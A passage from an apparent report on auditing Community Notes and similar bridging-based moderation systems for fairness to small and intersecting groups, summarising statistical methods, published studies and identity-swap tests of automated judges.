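Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, and *k* is larger when groups generally resemble each other. Suppose the system showed six of the ten harmful notes about a group, the average rate is 10%, and *k* is 30. Then *w* is 0.25 and the pooled rate is 22.5%, although the group's own rate is 60%. If the six were partly bad luck, 22.5% is probably the better estimate. But if the system does fail this group, pooling hides most of the failure, and it hides more when the group is smaller. An auditor who pools should also publish the raw counts, and could pool towards the rate for similar groups, such as other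 small religious communities, instead of the overall average.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) combines standard tests for large groups with Bayesian estimates for small ones. It also calculates the smallest gap that an audit could detect at each group size. Smaller gaps fall in what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", where there is too little data to reject the hypothesis of fairness. Publishing this limit for every group would stop readers from taking "no significant difference" to mean "no harm" when the auditor had only 15 notes to analyze.

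### Intersecting subgroups

A system can treat every listed group equally and still fail people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and gave an example. Half of a population is black and half white, and half of each is male. A classifier accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts 50% of each race and each gender, so auditing race and gender separately finds no disparity, even though it rejects every black woman. A bridged system could, for example, reject notes about Dalit women in the same way while its results for caste and for gender looked balanced.

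Checking every combination of attributes quickly becomes impossible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups from three yes-or-no attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. At 290 people per subgroup, an audit would need about 750,000 people, even if all the subgroups were the same size. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a mistreated subgroup among all the combinations is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine-learning methods worked well enough on the real data they tried. An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because someone can always define a group afterwards as the people the system got wrong.

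To make the problem manageable, Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit:

group's share × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ limit

The measure weights a group's gap in approval by the group's share of raters, because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. But almost the same calculation makes the bridging score insensitive to small groups. In the example with 1,000 raters, the affected group made up 4% of raters, and its approval rate was 10%, against 77.2% overall. Multiplying the 67.2-point gap by the group's share gives about 2.7 points (0.027), close to the 2.8 points by which the group's objections lowered the overall approval rate. With a limit of 0.03, an auditor using this measure would pass the system that published the harmful note.

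Himmelreich and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, however badly the system treats it. The rule can also discourage data collection. If a group has a 70-point gap and makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.007, which is under the limit. If the auditor collects more cases and the group's share rises to 20%, the product rises to 0.14, which is over the limit, although the system treats the group no differently.

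They propose setting one minimum standard for all groups and deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the system should handle at least 70% of the notes about each group correctly, and it handled 15 of 25 correctly for one group. That is 60%, with a 90% interval of about 44% to 76%. The system passes under their "optimist's" rule because the true rate could be 70% or higher, but fails under their "pessimist's" rule because it could also be lower than 70%.

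The optimist's rule gives an operator a reason not to collect more data. Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this on standard datasets and found that the score generally rose with more data. However, they were adding training data, which tends to improve the model. An auditor who collects more judgments about a finished system doesn't improve it, so the bad incentive remains. The pessimist's rule gives the operator a reason to collect more judgments, but it would fail any system if applied to 2,592 subgroups. A workable compromise is to apply the pessimist's rule to a short list of groups, including a few combinations, that people with local knowledge have named in advance, and to treat a search through all the other combinations as a source of leads.

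### Tolerances and active querying

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether every group's gap is exactly zero, and hardly any system would pass that test on an archive of millions of notes. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) instead test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets beforehand. In the invented table, the interval for the protective-withheld gap is 8 to 16 points, so this approach would confirm a violation at a tolerance of 5 points but not at 10.

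They found the same sensitivity in the COMPAS data. Among defendants with high-risk scores, the share who reoffended was higher for black defendants than for white ones by at least 2.51 points, at 90% confidence. That confirms a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points. An operator who set the tolerance after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the audit confirmed a violation. When the possible harm is to a small group, it makes sense for its members to have a say in setting the tolerance.

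Tang and colleagues also distinguish certifying a violation, where the main worry is a false accusation, from screening, where it is missing a violation. In one simulation they divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount. Their most sensitive screening method found 58% of the violations, with an average share of false flags of 16%. The certification method found 19%, with an average share of 4%. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, screening raised at least one false flag in 90% of the simulated audits, against 5% for certification. With about 38 observations per group, as in this simulation, an auditor could reasonably use screening to decide which groups' notes to read closely, but not to announce that a system is discriminating.

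Judgments of harm are expensive, so some methods are designed to need fewer of them. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a technique by Gao and Gronsbell that combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. A statistical model predicts the missing labels, and the known labels are used to calibrate the predictions. An auditor might have judges assess 300 notes and use a model to estimate the judgments for the rest. The auditor would have to check the calibration within each group, since a model that recognises insults in English may miss them in Punjabi.

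Active querying goes further by letting the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, use it to estimate the largest gap in a model's verdicts between any two groups and identify which group is worse off. They also consider an owner who alters some answers to hide the gap, and show that a version of the method still works if the chance of altering an answer is below one half. The method suits a language model that judges notes, because an auditor can send it as many items as the owner allows. It is much less useful for Community Notes itself, where every new verdict requires a crowd of raters. Because the method compares rates of favourable verdicts, the auditor still has to find out whether the items deserved them.

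A model can also change during the audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) observe that thorough audits can take months. They study which updates would leave the audited gap between groups unchanged. Their approach requires the owner to disclose what kinds of model the update might produce. Without that disclosure, the results apply only to the version the auditor tested.

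### When group membership is unknown

An auditor can label items by the group they concern without using personal data. But to find out what a group's members thought of a note, or how often they saw it, the auditor has to know which users belong to the group. Platforms rarely record religion, caste or disability, and Tang and colleagues list missing attributes of this kind as an open problem for their method.

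The most direct solution is to ask people which groups they belong to. Self-report lets them describe themselves in their own terms, and it is often the only way to identify groups with no outward sign, such as people with invisible disabilities. The main error comes from people who don't answer. Suppose a note harmed 100 of a community's 200 members and made many of them wary of identifying themselves. If 30% of the harmed members and 60% of the unharmed members reply, 33% of respondents will have been harmed, compared with 50% of the community. Some people may also claim membership falsely, especially if members' answers can block a note.

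The alternative is to infer membership from a proxy such as surname, language, location or the accounts a person follows. When a group is small, even an accurate proxy can pick out more non-members than members. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 40 of them members, a surname list that catches 80% of members and wrongly includes 5% of everyone else would pick out 32 members and 48 non-members. Approval among these 80 people is 52%, against 79% among the rest, so a true gap of 70 points appears as a gap of 27.

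If the proxy's errors have nothing to do with people's opinions, the auditor can correct for them:

observed gap = true gap × (share of members among those labelled members − share of members among everyone else)

In the example, the shares are 40% and 0.9%, and dividing 27.4 points by their difference, 0.391, gives the original 70. To estimate the two shares, the auditor needs a smaller sample in which people have stated their membership, so a proxy reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for self-report. The proxy's errors are also often related to people's opinions. A surname list misses converts and people who took a spouse's name, while a proxy based on the accounts people follow picks out the most active members, whose views may be stronger than other members' views. These errors can bias the result in either direction, and the formula won't remove that bias.

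Inferring people's group membership also creates a risk, because a leaked file of guesses about who is transgender or belongs to a persecuted sect could do more damage than the notes the auditor set out to examine.

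## What studies of Community Notes show about disagreement beyond left and right

Researchers don't have information about raters' religion, caste or disability, so those who suspect that Community Notes overlooks some kinds of disagreement have searched the ratings for patterns that the left–right axis doesn't explain. Andreou and Sirivianos found the clearest one when they refitted the model with a second axis. Others have compared countries and languages, or looked at how raters behaved after the rules changed. There is good evidence that the bridging axis leaves out real disagreement, but much less evidence about how this affects any particular group outside the main political divide.

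### Testing for a second axis

An extra axis always helps a model fit the ratings it was trained on, because it gives the model more numbers to adjust. To test whether a second axis captured anything real, Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. The table gives the typical error on a scale where "Not Helpful" is 0 and "Helpful" is 1. They calculated the improvements in the table before rounding.

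| Number of axes | Error on hidden ratings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 | |
| One | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| Two | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| Three | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

With no axes, the model uses only each rater's leniency and each note's general appeal. Adding a second axis improves the predictions about a quarter as much as adding the first, and a third adds almost nothing. Across five random choices of hidden ratings, the second axis improved the predictions by 0.015 to 0.030 each time.

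They also ran the test on shuffled data, keeping the record of who had rated which note but redistributing the ratings at random, which destroyed any link between raters' viewpoints and their ratings. On this data, a model with two axes predicted the hidden ratings no better than a model with none, yet the second axis still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions. It accounts for 43% in the real data, so that figure alone is no evidence of a second axis. An auditor who thinks they have found an axis for a religious or linguistic minority needs to check the error on hidden ratings too.

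The second axis might still have reflected what notes were about instead of what raters believed. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed the notes they had labelled as being about COVID or the war in Ukraine. They estimated each rater's position from eight other topics, such as guns, climate and scams, and then fixed those positions. They used half of the ratings on COVID notes to place the notes and predicted the other half. The prediction error was 0.3348 with one axis and 0.2705 with two. For Ukraine, it fell from 0.3517 to 0.2822. On both topics, the second axis helped more than the first, and the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the second-axis positions among raters. People's ratings of notes on other topics therefore help predict how they will rate notes about COVID or Ukraine, even after accounting for left and right.

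An auditor could adapt this test to a small group by hiding every note about the group and checking whether raters' positions, learned from the other notes, predict who objects to the hidden ones. If they do, the objections probably reflect a broader outlook. If they don't, but the same people keep objecting to notes about the group, the disagreement is specific to that subject, and an axis learned from other notes won't represent it.

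### What the second axis might represent

COVID and Ukraine notes lie furthest from zero on the second axis. Immigration notes lie close to zero on it, although they divide raters on the first axis more than notes on any of the other nine topics. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that the second axis represents trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, which can differ between people who agree about immigration.

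This label is their interpretation, since they had no survey of raters' attitudes. In the COVID and Ukraine test, the second axis also correlated weakly with both axes of the main model, at 0.26 in absolute value for each. So the test shows that some second viewpoint carries over between topics, but not that this viewpoint is trust in institutions. Part of the axis may reflect region or language. X assigns raters to groups by region, country or language, and these groups explain 7.1% of the variation among active raters on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the first.

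None of the ten topics is religion, caste, disability or gender identity. The topics come from a list of mostly English keywords, which matched only 21% of the notes. Even if notes about Dalits or deaf people lay far from the center of one of the axes, the topic averages would not show it.

The axes also depend heavily on a small number of raters. The most active 1% of raters supply 23% of all ratings, and the most active 10% supply 62%. A community whose members rate only occasionally will have less influence on the axes than an equally large community whose members rate often.

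### Notes that divide raters on the second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos then took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the first axis and sorted them into fifths by their distance from zero on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those in the fifth nearest zero and 11.7% of those in the fifth furthest from it.

The minimum of 100 ratings makes the comparison fairer because notes that divide raters on the second axis attract about half as many ratings. Without the minimum, the publication rate falls from 45.8% to 2.7%, a seventeenfold difference. The difference is still sixfold when the minimum is applied.

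X would still withhold these notes under its present rule if the model had a second axis, and some of them may simply be less helpful. But the second axis would show that raters at one end of it found a note helpful, whereas the one-axis model records only that the note is weakly polarised and has modest appeal.

The result also doesn't carry over to small groups, because their objections barely affect the intercept. The fall from 71.5% to 11.7% is therefore evidence about notes that X withholds when a large part of the crowd disagrees about something other than politics, but not about harmful notes that X publishes over the objections of a few people.

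### One axis in thirteen countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) asked whether the single axis in the Community Notes model matches real political divisions outside the United States, where Twitter developed the system. They refitted the one-axis model to 133 million ratings submitted up to March 2025 and did not look for a second axis.

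Contributors are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't look up raters' politics. Instead, they estimated each post author's political position from the members of parliament the author followed. They calibrated the estimates with an expert survey of parties, then checked whether an author's position predicted which side of zero the notes on their posts would fall. In the United States, 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and 95% of those on posts by Democrats fell on the other.

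Accuracy averaged 0.81 across 13 countries, from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.81 means that, given one note from each side of the axis, the authors' positions would put the two in the right order 81% of the time. In most of these countries the axis was close to left against right, but in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

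One model can capture the main divide in so many countries partly because the same people rate notes from several of them. About 60% of contributors who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, though only 7% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. Ratings from these shared contributors align the national divides on a single axis. They don't help the model capture a divide that matters mainly in one country, such as caste in India. India was not among the 13 countries studied, so the results don't show what the axis represents there.

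X publishes notes on the most divisive subjects least often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied notes containing election-related words from one month before to one week after four national elections. In the United States in 2024, X published 6.9% of these notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes from the same weeks. The gaps were smaller in the United Kingdom (8.2% against 10.9%), France (12.8% against 16.8%) and Germany (8.6% against 11.9%). By contrast, X published 39% of American notes that mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the low rates for divisive subjects follow from the design, because a note needs approval from both sides, so a true note that only one side accepts goes unpublished.

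Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that one axis captures the main political divide even when they take attitudes to elites into account, while Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that one axis is not enough. They can both be right, because an axis can follow the largest divide closely and still miss a smaller one. An accuracy of 0.81 leaves plenty of disagreement unexplained, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't fit a second axis to see whether it would explain more. Andreou and Sirivianos did, but they had no independent measure of anybody's politics and cite the 13-country study to support their left–right label.

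The results for Japan and Brazil suggest that a one-axis model may already capture some of what the second axis measures, but if so, it captures very little. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, a note's distance from zero on the second axis explains only 2.1% of the variation in its distance from zero in a one-axis model.

The papers therefore describe two ways X can withhold a useful note. The model detects the disagreement over an election note, and X's rule withholds the note because of it. When a note splits people who trust institutions from people who don't, the model detects only lukewarm approval. An auditor can find the first kind by sorting notes by factor, but needs a different model to find the second.

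Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also suggest why non-political posts are more likely than political ones to receive a published note (18.5% against 11.9%). Raters with opposing politics may share a view of the subject, such as which football team they support. The system would then count agreement between two fans of the same club as bridging because one is left-wing and the other right-wing. The researchers couldn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the same thing could happen when raters from both camps share a majority religion and the note is about a minority one.

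### Language and the number of ratings

Language is the only characteristic of an outside group that researchers have compared across the whole archive, because they can detect it from the notes themselves. Every auditor must also decide whether to adjust for the number of ratings, and the language comparison illustrates that decision well.

The low Greek publication rate in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, 7.76%, comes from 149 published notes out of 1,921. But the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X rarely publishes notes with few ratings. To allow for this, they divided the notes into six bands, from 5–9 ratings to 500 or more, and calculated

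adjusted rate = sum over all bands of (share of all notes in the band × Greek publication rate in the band)

This estimates what the Greek rate would be if Greek notes attracted as many ratings as notes in general. An invented example with two bands shows how much difference it can make.

| Ratings per note | Share of all notes | Published, all notes | Share of the language's notes | Published, this language |
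|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 40% | 2% | 80% | 2% |
| 20 or more | 60% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 5.6% |

The language's unadjusted rate is about half the overall rate. Its adjusted rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.8%, which is above the overall rate.

The adjusted rate for Greek is 11.68%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 13.5%, so it doesn't differ clearly from the overall rate of 10.85%. The rate for Arabic rose from 12.24% to 18.41%, and for Korean from 14.19% to 22.83%, but for Hindi it rose only from 8.39% to 9.29%. The median Hindi note has 31 ratings, not far below normal, so a shortage of raters explains little of the gap. Andreou and Sirivianos have no explanation for the rest. They identified languages by script and accents, so "Hindi" here means any note in the Devanagari script, whatever its language.

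A single adjusted rate can hide a mixed pattern. Greek notes did worse than other notes in every band below 100 ratings. They did better only at 100 or more ratings, and just 267 Greek notes have that many. Those 267 are 14% of the Greek notes but get 24% of the weight in the adjusted rate, because 24% of all notes have 100 or more ratings. An auditor should publish the results for each band alongside the adjusted rate.

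#### When adjusting hides the harm

If the language in the invented example has 1,000 notes, X publishes 56 of them, but it would publish 128 at the adjusted rate. Readers of that language are still missing 72 notes, even though the adjustment makes the language look well served. For Greek, the same calculation gives 224 published notes instead of 149.

The adjusted rate helps to show whether the system treats notes with similar numbers of ratings alike, while the unadjusted rate shows what share of the notes people write reaches readers. If too few people can rate a group's notes, adjusting for the number of ratings hides that problem.

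The same applies to outside groups that share everyone else's language. If members of a religious minority stop rating because their objections never seem to count, notes about them collect fewer ratings, and X publishes fewer of those notes. An auditor who adjusts for the number of ratings would treat the shortage of ratings as external to the system, although the system helped to cause it.

Publication may also increase the number of ratings, because more people can see a published note. This is partly why Andreou and Sirivianos report both rates. Neither rate covers the notes with the fewest ratings, because they dropped all notes with fewer than five before starting their analysis. Such notes made up 17% of those in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data.

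The adjusted rate is most useful for choosing a remedy. Greek notes don't do badly when they get plenty of ratings, so Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more Greek-speaking raters. If the notes did badly even then, X might need to change the rule for them. Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering the publication threshold for small languages, because a small pool of raters is the easiest for a coordinated group to take over. For languages with too few potential raters, they recommend fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

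#### Languages with almost no notes

*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) gives a better picture of these shortages because it sets no minimum number of ratings. It covers all 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025. Five languages accounted for more than 90% of them. Another 48 languages had fewer than 100 notes each, and X had published none in 42 of these, although raters had rejected notes in 17 of the 48.

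Stewart and colleagues often found much lower publication rates than Andreou and Sirivianos did, such as 7.14% instead of 12.13% for German and 7.27% instead of 12.24% for Arabic. The studies cover different periods and detect languages differently, but part of the gap probably comes from notes with fewer than five ratings, which only Stewart and colleagues counted.

A language with few notes can still have a high publication rate. Serbian had only 1,818 notes but the highest rate among the 15 largest languages, at 24%, while Polish had three times as many notes and the lowest rate, at 6%. The number of speakers doesn't explain participation. Contributors wrote more than twice as many notes in Hebrew as in Arabic, although Arabic has far more speakers and X introduced Community Notes in Israel and several Arabic-speaking countries in the same month.

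India is among the countries that post most on X, but contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes across seven of its languages, including 391 in Hindi and 111 in Urdu. This may be partly because India joined the programme only in April 2024.

Fact-checking sources are also unevenly distributed across languages. X published 12.7% of notes that cited a certified fact-checking organisation and 8.1% of other notes, but 24 languages each have only one certified organisation that publishes mainly in that language.

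Stewart and colleagues caution that a language might have few notes because its speakers share few checkable falsehoods on X, or because bilingual users post in another language. Their software also assigned every note to a language, even when the match was uncertain, so the counts for the rarest languages are the least reliable.

### How raters adapt to the rule

All of these comparisons treat the ratings as contributors' sincere opinions, but contributors know something about how the system works and may rate differently because of it.

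Bridging replaced the older rule, a simple 84% threshold, at the end of February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared English-language notes from the eight months before the change with notes from the seven months after. Raters' positions on the axis had formed two distinct clusters, which became less distinct after the change.

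They also built a network of who approved and disapproved of whose notes, which doesn't rely on the fitted axis. Their alignment score is 1 if contributors split perfectly into two opposing blocs, and 0 if they are no more divided than expected by chance. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative relationships rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors disapproved of each other's notes more often, but their disapproval followed the main divide less closely.

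This could mean that other disagreements, including those of outside groups, had become more visible. The researchers can't confirm this because they didn't compare topics. They also had no control group, and the number of raters doubled between the two periods, although the results were similar for contributors active in both. Outside evaluators rated the later notes more helpful on average, but with only 160 notes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

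Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller camp shrank after the September 2022 change to writing rights, and that publication rose less for controversial topics than for others. X had relaxed its publication standard at about the same time, so publication rose for both. The share of posts whose first note was eventually published rose from 6.1% to 12.6% for controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% for other topics. Raters in the smaller camp also turned away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

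In both studies, raters' positions moved towards the middle. Bertani and colleagues treat this as a decline in polarisation, and Alimohammadi and colleagues treat it as a sign that people were hiding their disagreement. The ratings can't show which interpretation is right, because a contributor who has been persuaded gives the same rating as one who is hiding disagreement. Asking contributors for a second, private rating that doesn't affect their standing would be one way to tell them apart.

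Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra negative ratings came from contributors who rated notes "Not Helpful" as an easy way to earn writing rights. This is doubtful because Alimohammadi and colleagues date that incentive to September 2022, the last month of the period that Bertani and colleagues examined.

Alimohammadi and colleagues also describe conformity with a simple formula:

rating given = *ρ* × own judgment + (1 − *ρ*) × expected outcome

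Here *ρ* is the weight that contributors give to their own judgment, and it is lower for controversial notes. Suppose a member of the congregation thinks the note with the mistranslated prayer deserves 0 but expects it to end up at 0.8. If *ρ* is 0.6, the member's rating becomes 0.32, which on the real three-point scale might mean choosing "Somewhat Helpful" instead of "Not Helpful". The fitted model can recover how helpful people really find each note when everyone rates honestly (*ρ* = 1), but otherwise its estimates are biased, and an auditor who refits it will get biased estimates too.

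They propose to stop rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome and to give more weight to those whose ratings the model can predict well. A contributor who consistently sides with the smaller camp would keep their influence. In their tests, the change reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7%.

However, the remedy could work against outside groups. Suppose the model's predictions for one rater are usually off by 0.2, but are off by 0.8 on the one note in ten that concerns the rater's community. The average squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.04 for a second rater whose predictions are always off by 0.2. Because the weight is inversely proportional to this error, the first rater would have only 40% of the second rater's influence on every note. With a single axis, the method can't distinguish a well-founded objection that the axis doesn't represent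 from careless rating.

### Religion, caste, disability and gender identity

None of the studies discussed here compares notes by the religion, caste, disability or gender identity of the people they affect. In Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues' review of four years of research, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), the work on biased rating is mainly about political partisanship. The review mentions the risk that underrepresented voices will be marginalised, but an auditor would need measurements for particular groups.

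Language is a poor substitute for these characteristics. A note in Hindi may be about Muslims, Dalits or cricket, and its raters may belong to any caste. If X published more Hindi notes about cricket, the rate for Hindi would improve even if notes that protected Dalits fared worse. Trust in institutions is also a poor substitute, because the members of the congregation may disagree about vaccines as much as their neighbours do and still be unanimous about the prayer.

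The closest evidence comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's supplementary material. They used a language model trained on party manifestos to sort political posts by subject. One category, "Equality", covers discrimination and underprivileged groups, and its most typical words include "trans", "black", "women" and "racist". Posts in this category, like those about human rights and corruption, were among the least likely to have a published note. They also listed words that are less common in published notes than in unpublished ones, including "Muslim" and "Hindu" for India, "trans" and "gender" for Britain, and "racism" for France.

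These results are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that the system fails the groups named. A note containing the word "trans" may correct a falsehood about transgender people or repeat one. If most of the withheld notes were hostile, the low publication rate would be protecting the group. These subjects also divide left from right, so the rates could be low for the same reason that election notes are held back. An auditor could test both explanations by comparing notes at similar distances from zero on the main axis, and by asking members of each group which notes would have harmed or protected them.

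### The limits of X's public data

X releases the notes with only an identification number for each post they correct, so researchers have to retrieve the text themselves. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could do this for 83.5% of notes, because users had deleted the other posts. By the time of collection, 33.4% of posts with a published note had disappeared, compared with 15.1% of posts whose notes were still undecided or had been rejected.

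This can distort a comparison between groups. If X published notes on 100 out of 1,000 posts, the true rate would be 10%, but after deletions at these rates an auditor would find notes on about 67 out of 831, or 8%. If people who spread rumours about one group are quicker to delete their posts than those who spread them about another, the auditor would see a gap where none exists. Labelling the text of the note instead of the post avoids the problem, though it may be unclear from a short note whom the post was attacking.

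Another file lists posts for which users have requested a note. By March 2025 it held 4.8 million requests about 1.9 million posts, and contributors had proposed notes for only about one in eight of those posts. An auditor can start with this file to measure how often posts that need a note never get one. However, it omits rumours whose readers never ask for a correction, and a request doesn't prove that a post was false.

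X also keeps only the latest version of its data online, so nobody can now repeat Andreou and Sirivianos's full analysis from the public files. The files they downloaded on 14 June 2026 contained 212.9 million usable ratings, but those available by 5 July contained only 55.7 million. On the larger dataset, they had already found that adding a second axis reduced the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784. They had to use the smaller dataset to test a third axis.

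The loss matters most for small groups. The number of notes with enough ratings to analyse fell from 2.3 million to about 718,000. If notes about a small community disappeared at the same rate, an auditor who had 300 of them in June would have had about 90 in July. Auditors should save a complete copy of the data before starting, and keep it for others to check.

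## Tests that change only the group named in an item

Real notes about Sikhs and Baptists differ in subject, wording, sources and readership, so a gap between their publication rates could have many causes. An *identity-swap test* rules out most of them. The auditor changes only the group named in a single item and checks whether the verdict changes. Because the auditor writes the items, the test also works for groups that appear in too few real notes to compare.

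### Running the test

1. Write a template with a blank for the group, such as "This clip is from 2019. [Group] preachers often call for attacks on outsiders."
2. Decide in advance what the right verdict is. This template corrects a date but repeats a false claim about the group, so it is harmful whichever group fills the blank.
3. Fill the blank with each group in turn and change nothing else.
4. Submit each version separately and record the score and the verdict.
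5. Compare the versions of the same template.

In the invented results below, an automated judge gives each note a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 and approves it at 0.5 or above. All four templates are harmful, so the judge should reject every version.

| Template | Sikh version | Baptist version | Difference | Verdict changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.14 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | +0.08 | No |
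| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 | No |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | −0.05 | Yes |

Two figures summarise the results:

average gap = sum of the differences / number of templates

flip rate = templates whose verdict changes / number of templates

The average gap is 0.11 / 4, or about 0.03, and the flip rate is 50%. The two flips go in opposite directions, so the judge approves two of the four harmful notes about each group. A high flip rate with an average gap near zero suggests an erratic judge, while a consistent gap in one direction suggests that one group gets less protection. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) averages the absolute differences, which gives 0.08 here. That figure shows how far the scores move but not which group benefits.

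The auditor should report results for harmful and protective templates separately. If a judge approved more of the harmful notes about Sikhs and fewer of the protective ones, the two gaps could cancel out in a combined approval rate.

A real test needs many more templates. Suppose there are 200 harmful templates, and the judge approves both versions of 80 and rejects both versions of 96. It approves only the Sikh version of 18 and only the Baptist version of 6. The flip rate is 24 out of 200, or 12%. The judge approves 49% of the Sikh versions and 43% of the Baptist ones. If the named group made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time.

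Language models sometimes change their verdicts when nothing important has changed. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures this by comparing each model's verdict on a clean text with its verdict on a noisy copy that has the same meaning. An auditor can run a similar check by changing a comma or substituting a synonym instead of changing the group. If such edits flip 8% of verdicts, a 12% flip rate from changing the group is much less alarming, although noise wouldn't explain the 18-to-6 split.

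The flip rate also rises with the number of groups. If a judge makes random errors on 1% of versions, about 2% of pairs will have mixed verdicts, but so will about 7% of sets of seven. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, also report a measure that avoids this problem:

excess error = group's error rate − average error rate of the other groups on the same templates

If a judge wrongly approves 10% of the harmful notes about Sikhs, and an average of 4% of the same notes when the group named is changed to each of six others, the excess error for Sikhs is 6 percentage points.

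### Testing judges, raters and the whole pipeline

Automated judges and note writers are the easiest parts of a bridging system to test, because an auditor can send them thousands of items. Miller and colleagues describe an automated writer in which two models draft notes and a smaller one picks the best draft. To test the drafting models, the auditor gives them the same false post about each group and checks whether they correct it and how well they source the correction. To test the picker, the auditor gives it the same drafts with different groups named.

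The picker needs particular attention because it learned from past ratings. In some countries in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, words such as "trans" and "Muslim" were less common in published notes than in unpublished ones. A model trained to predict ratings could learn to avoid drafts containing these words, even when the drafts would protect the groups named.

However, a gap in such a model is hard to interpret. If real raters approve hostile notes about Sikhs more readily than hostile notes about Baptists, a model with the same gap is predicting their ratings accurately. To find out whether the gap comes from the raters or the model, the auditor has to test the raters too.

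When the raters are human, the auditor randomly assigns each rater one version of each template, because a rater who saw both would probably guess the purpose of the test and give them similar ratings. The auditor randomises separately within each camp so that each camp is equally represented in the two sets of ratings, then runs the bridging rule on each set. For Community Notes, this requires the raters' positions on the axis, which the auditor could estimate by first having them rate some ordinary notes from the public archive.

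Detecting a difference between 74% and 68% approval takes about 890 ratings of each version, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. The auditor can spread these over many templates, but needs more ratings if each person rates several notes.

None of the swap tests described here used human raters in this way, though two studies come close. *HateBuffer* (2025) randomised Korean-language posts among four groups of moderators, one of which saw the posts with the targeted group hidden. Its purpose was to protect moderators' well-being, but the same design could show whether naming a group changes their decisions. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) collected people's views on which comments to remove, then applied a simulated moderation rule to those views, much as an auditor would apply a bridging rule to each set of ratings.

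A whole-pipeline test starts with the same false post about each group and follows it through drafting, selection, rating and publication. Only this version measures what readers would see. But posting invented rumours about a minority on a live platform could cause the harm the auditor is looking for, so the test needs a closed copy of the system and therefore the operator's help.

### Why a gap can vanish at the next stage

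A publication threshold can hide a large gap in ratings or magnify a small one. If the global mean is 0.3 and both camps rate a note alike, the note's intercept is roughly its average rating minus 0.3. Suppose a harmful note averages 0.92 in its Sikh version and 0.80 in its Baptist version. The intercepts are about 0.62 and 0.50, both above the threshold of 0.40, so Community Notes would publish both versions despite the 0.12 gap in ratings. If another note averages 0.74 and 0.68, the intercepts are about 0.44 and 0.38, and Community Notes would publish only the Sikh version, although the gap in ratings is half as large.

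The effect also depends on which camps share the prejudice. Suppose a bridging rule scores each note by its lowest approval rate in any camp, and 75% of each camp approve the Baptist version of a harmful note. If prejudice against Sikhs raises approval of the Sikh version by 20 points in one camp only, that version still scores 75%, the same as the Baptist version. If it raises approval by 10 points in both camps, the score rises to 85%. The average approval is the same in both cases, but bridging provides some protection only when the prejudice is one-sided.

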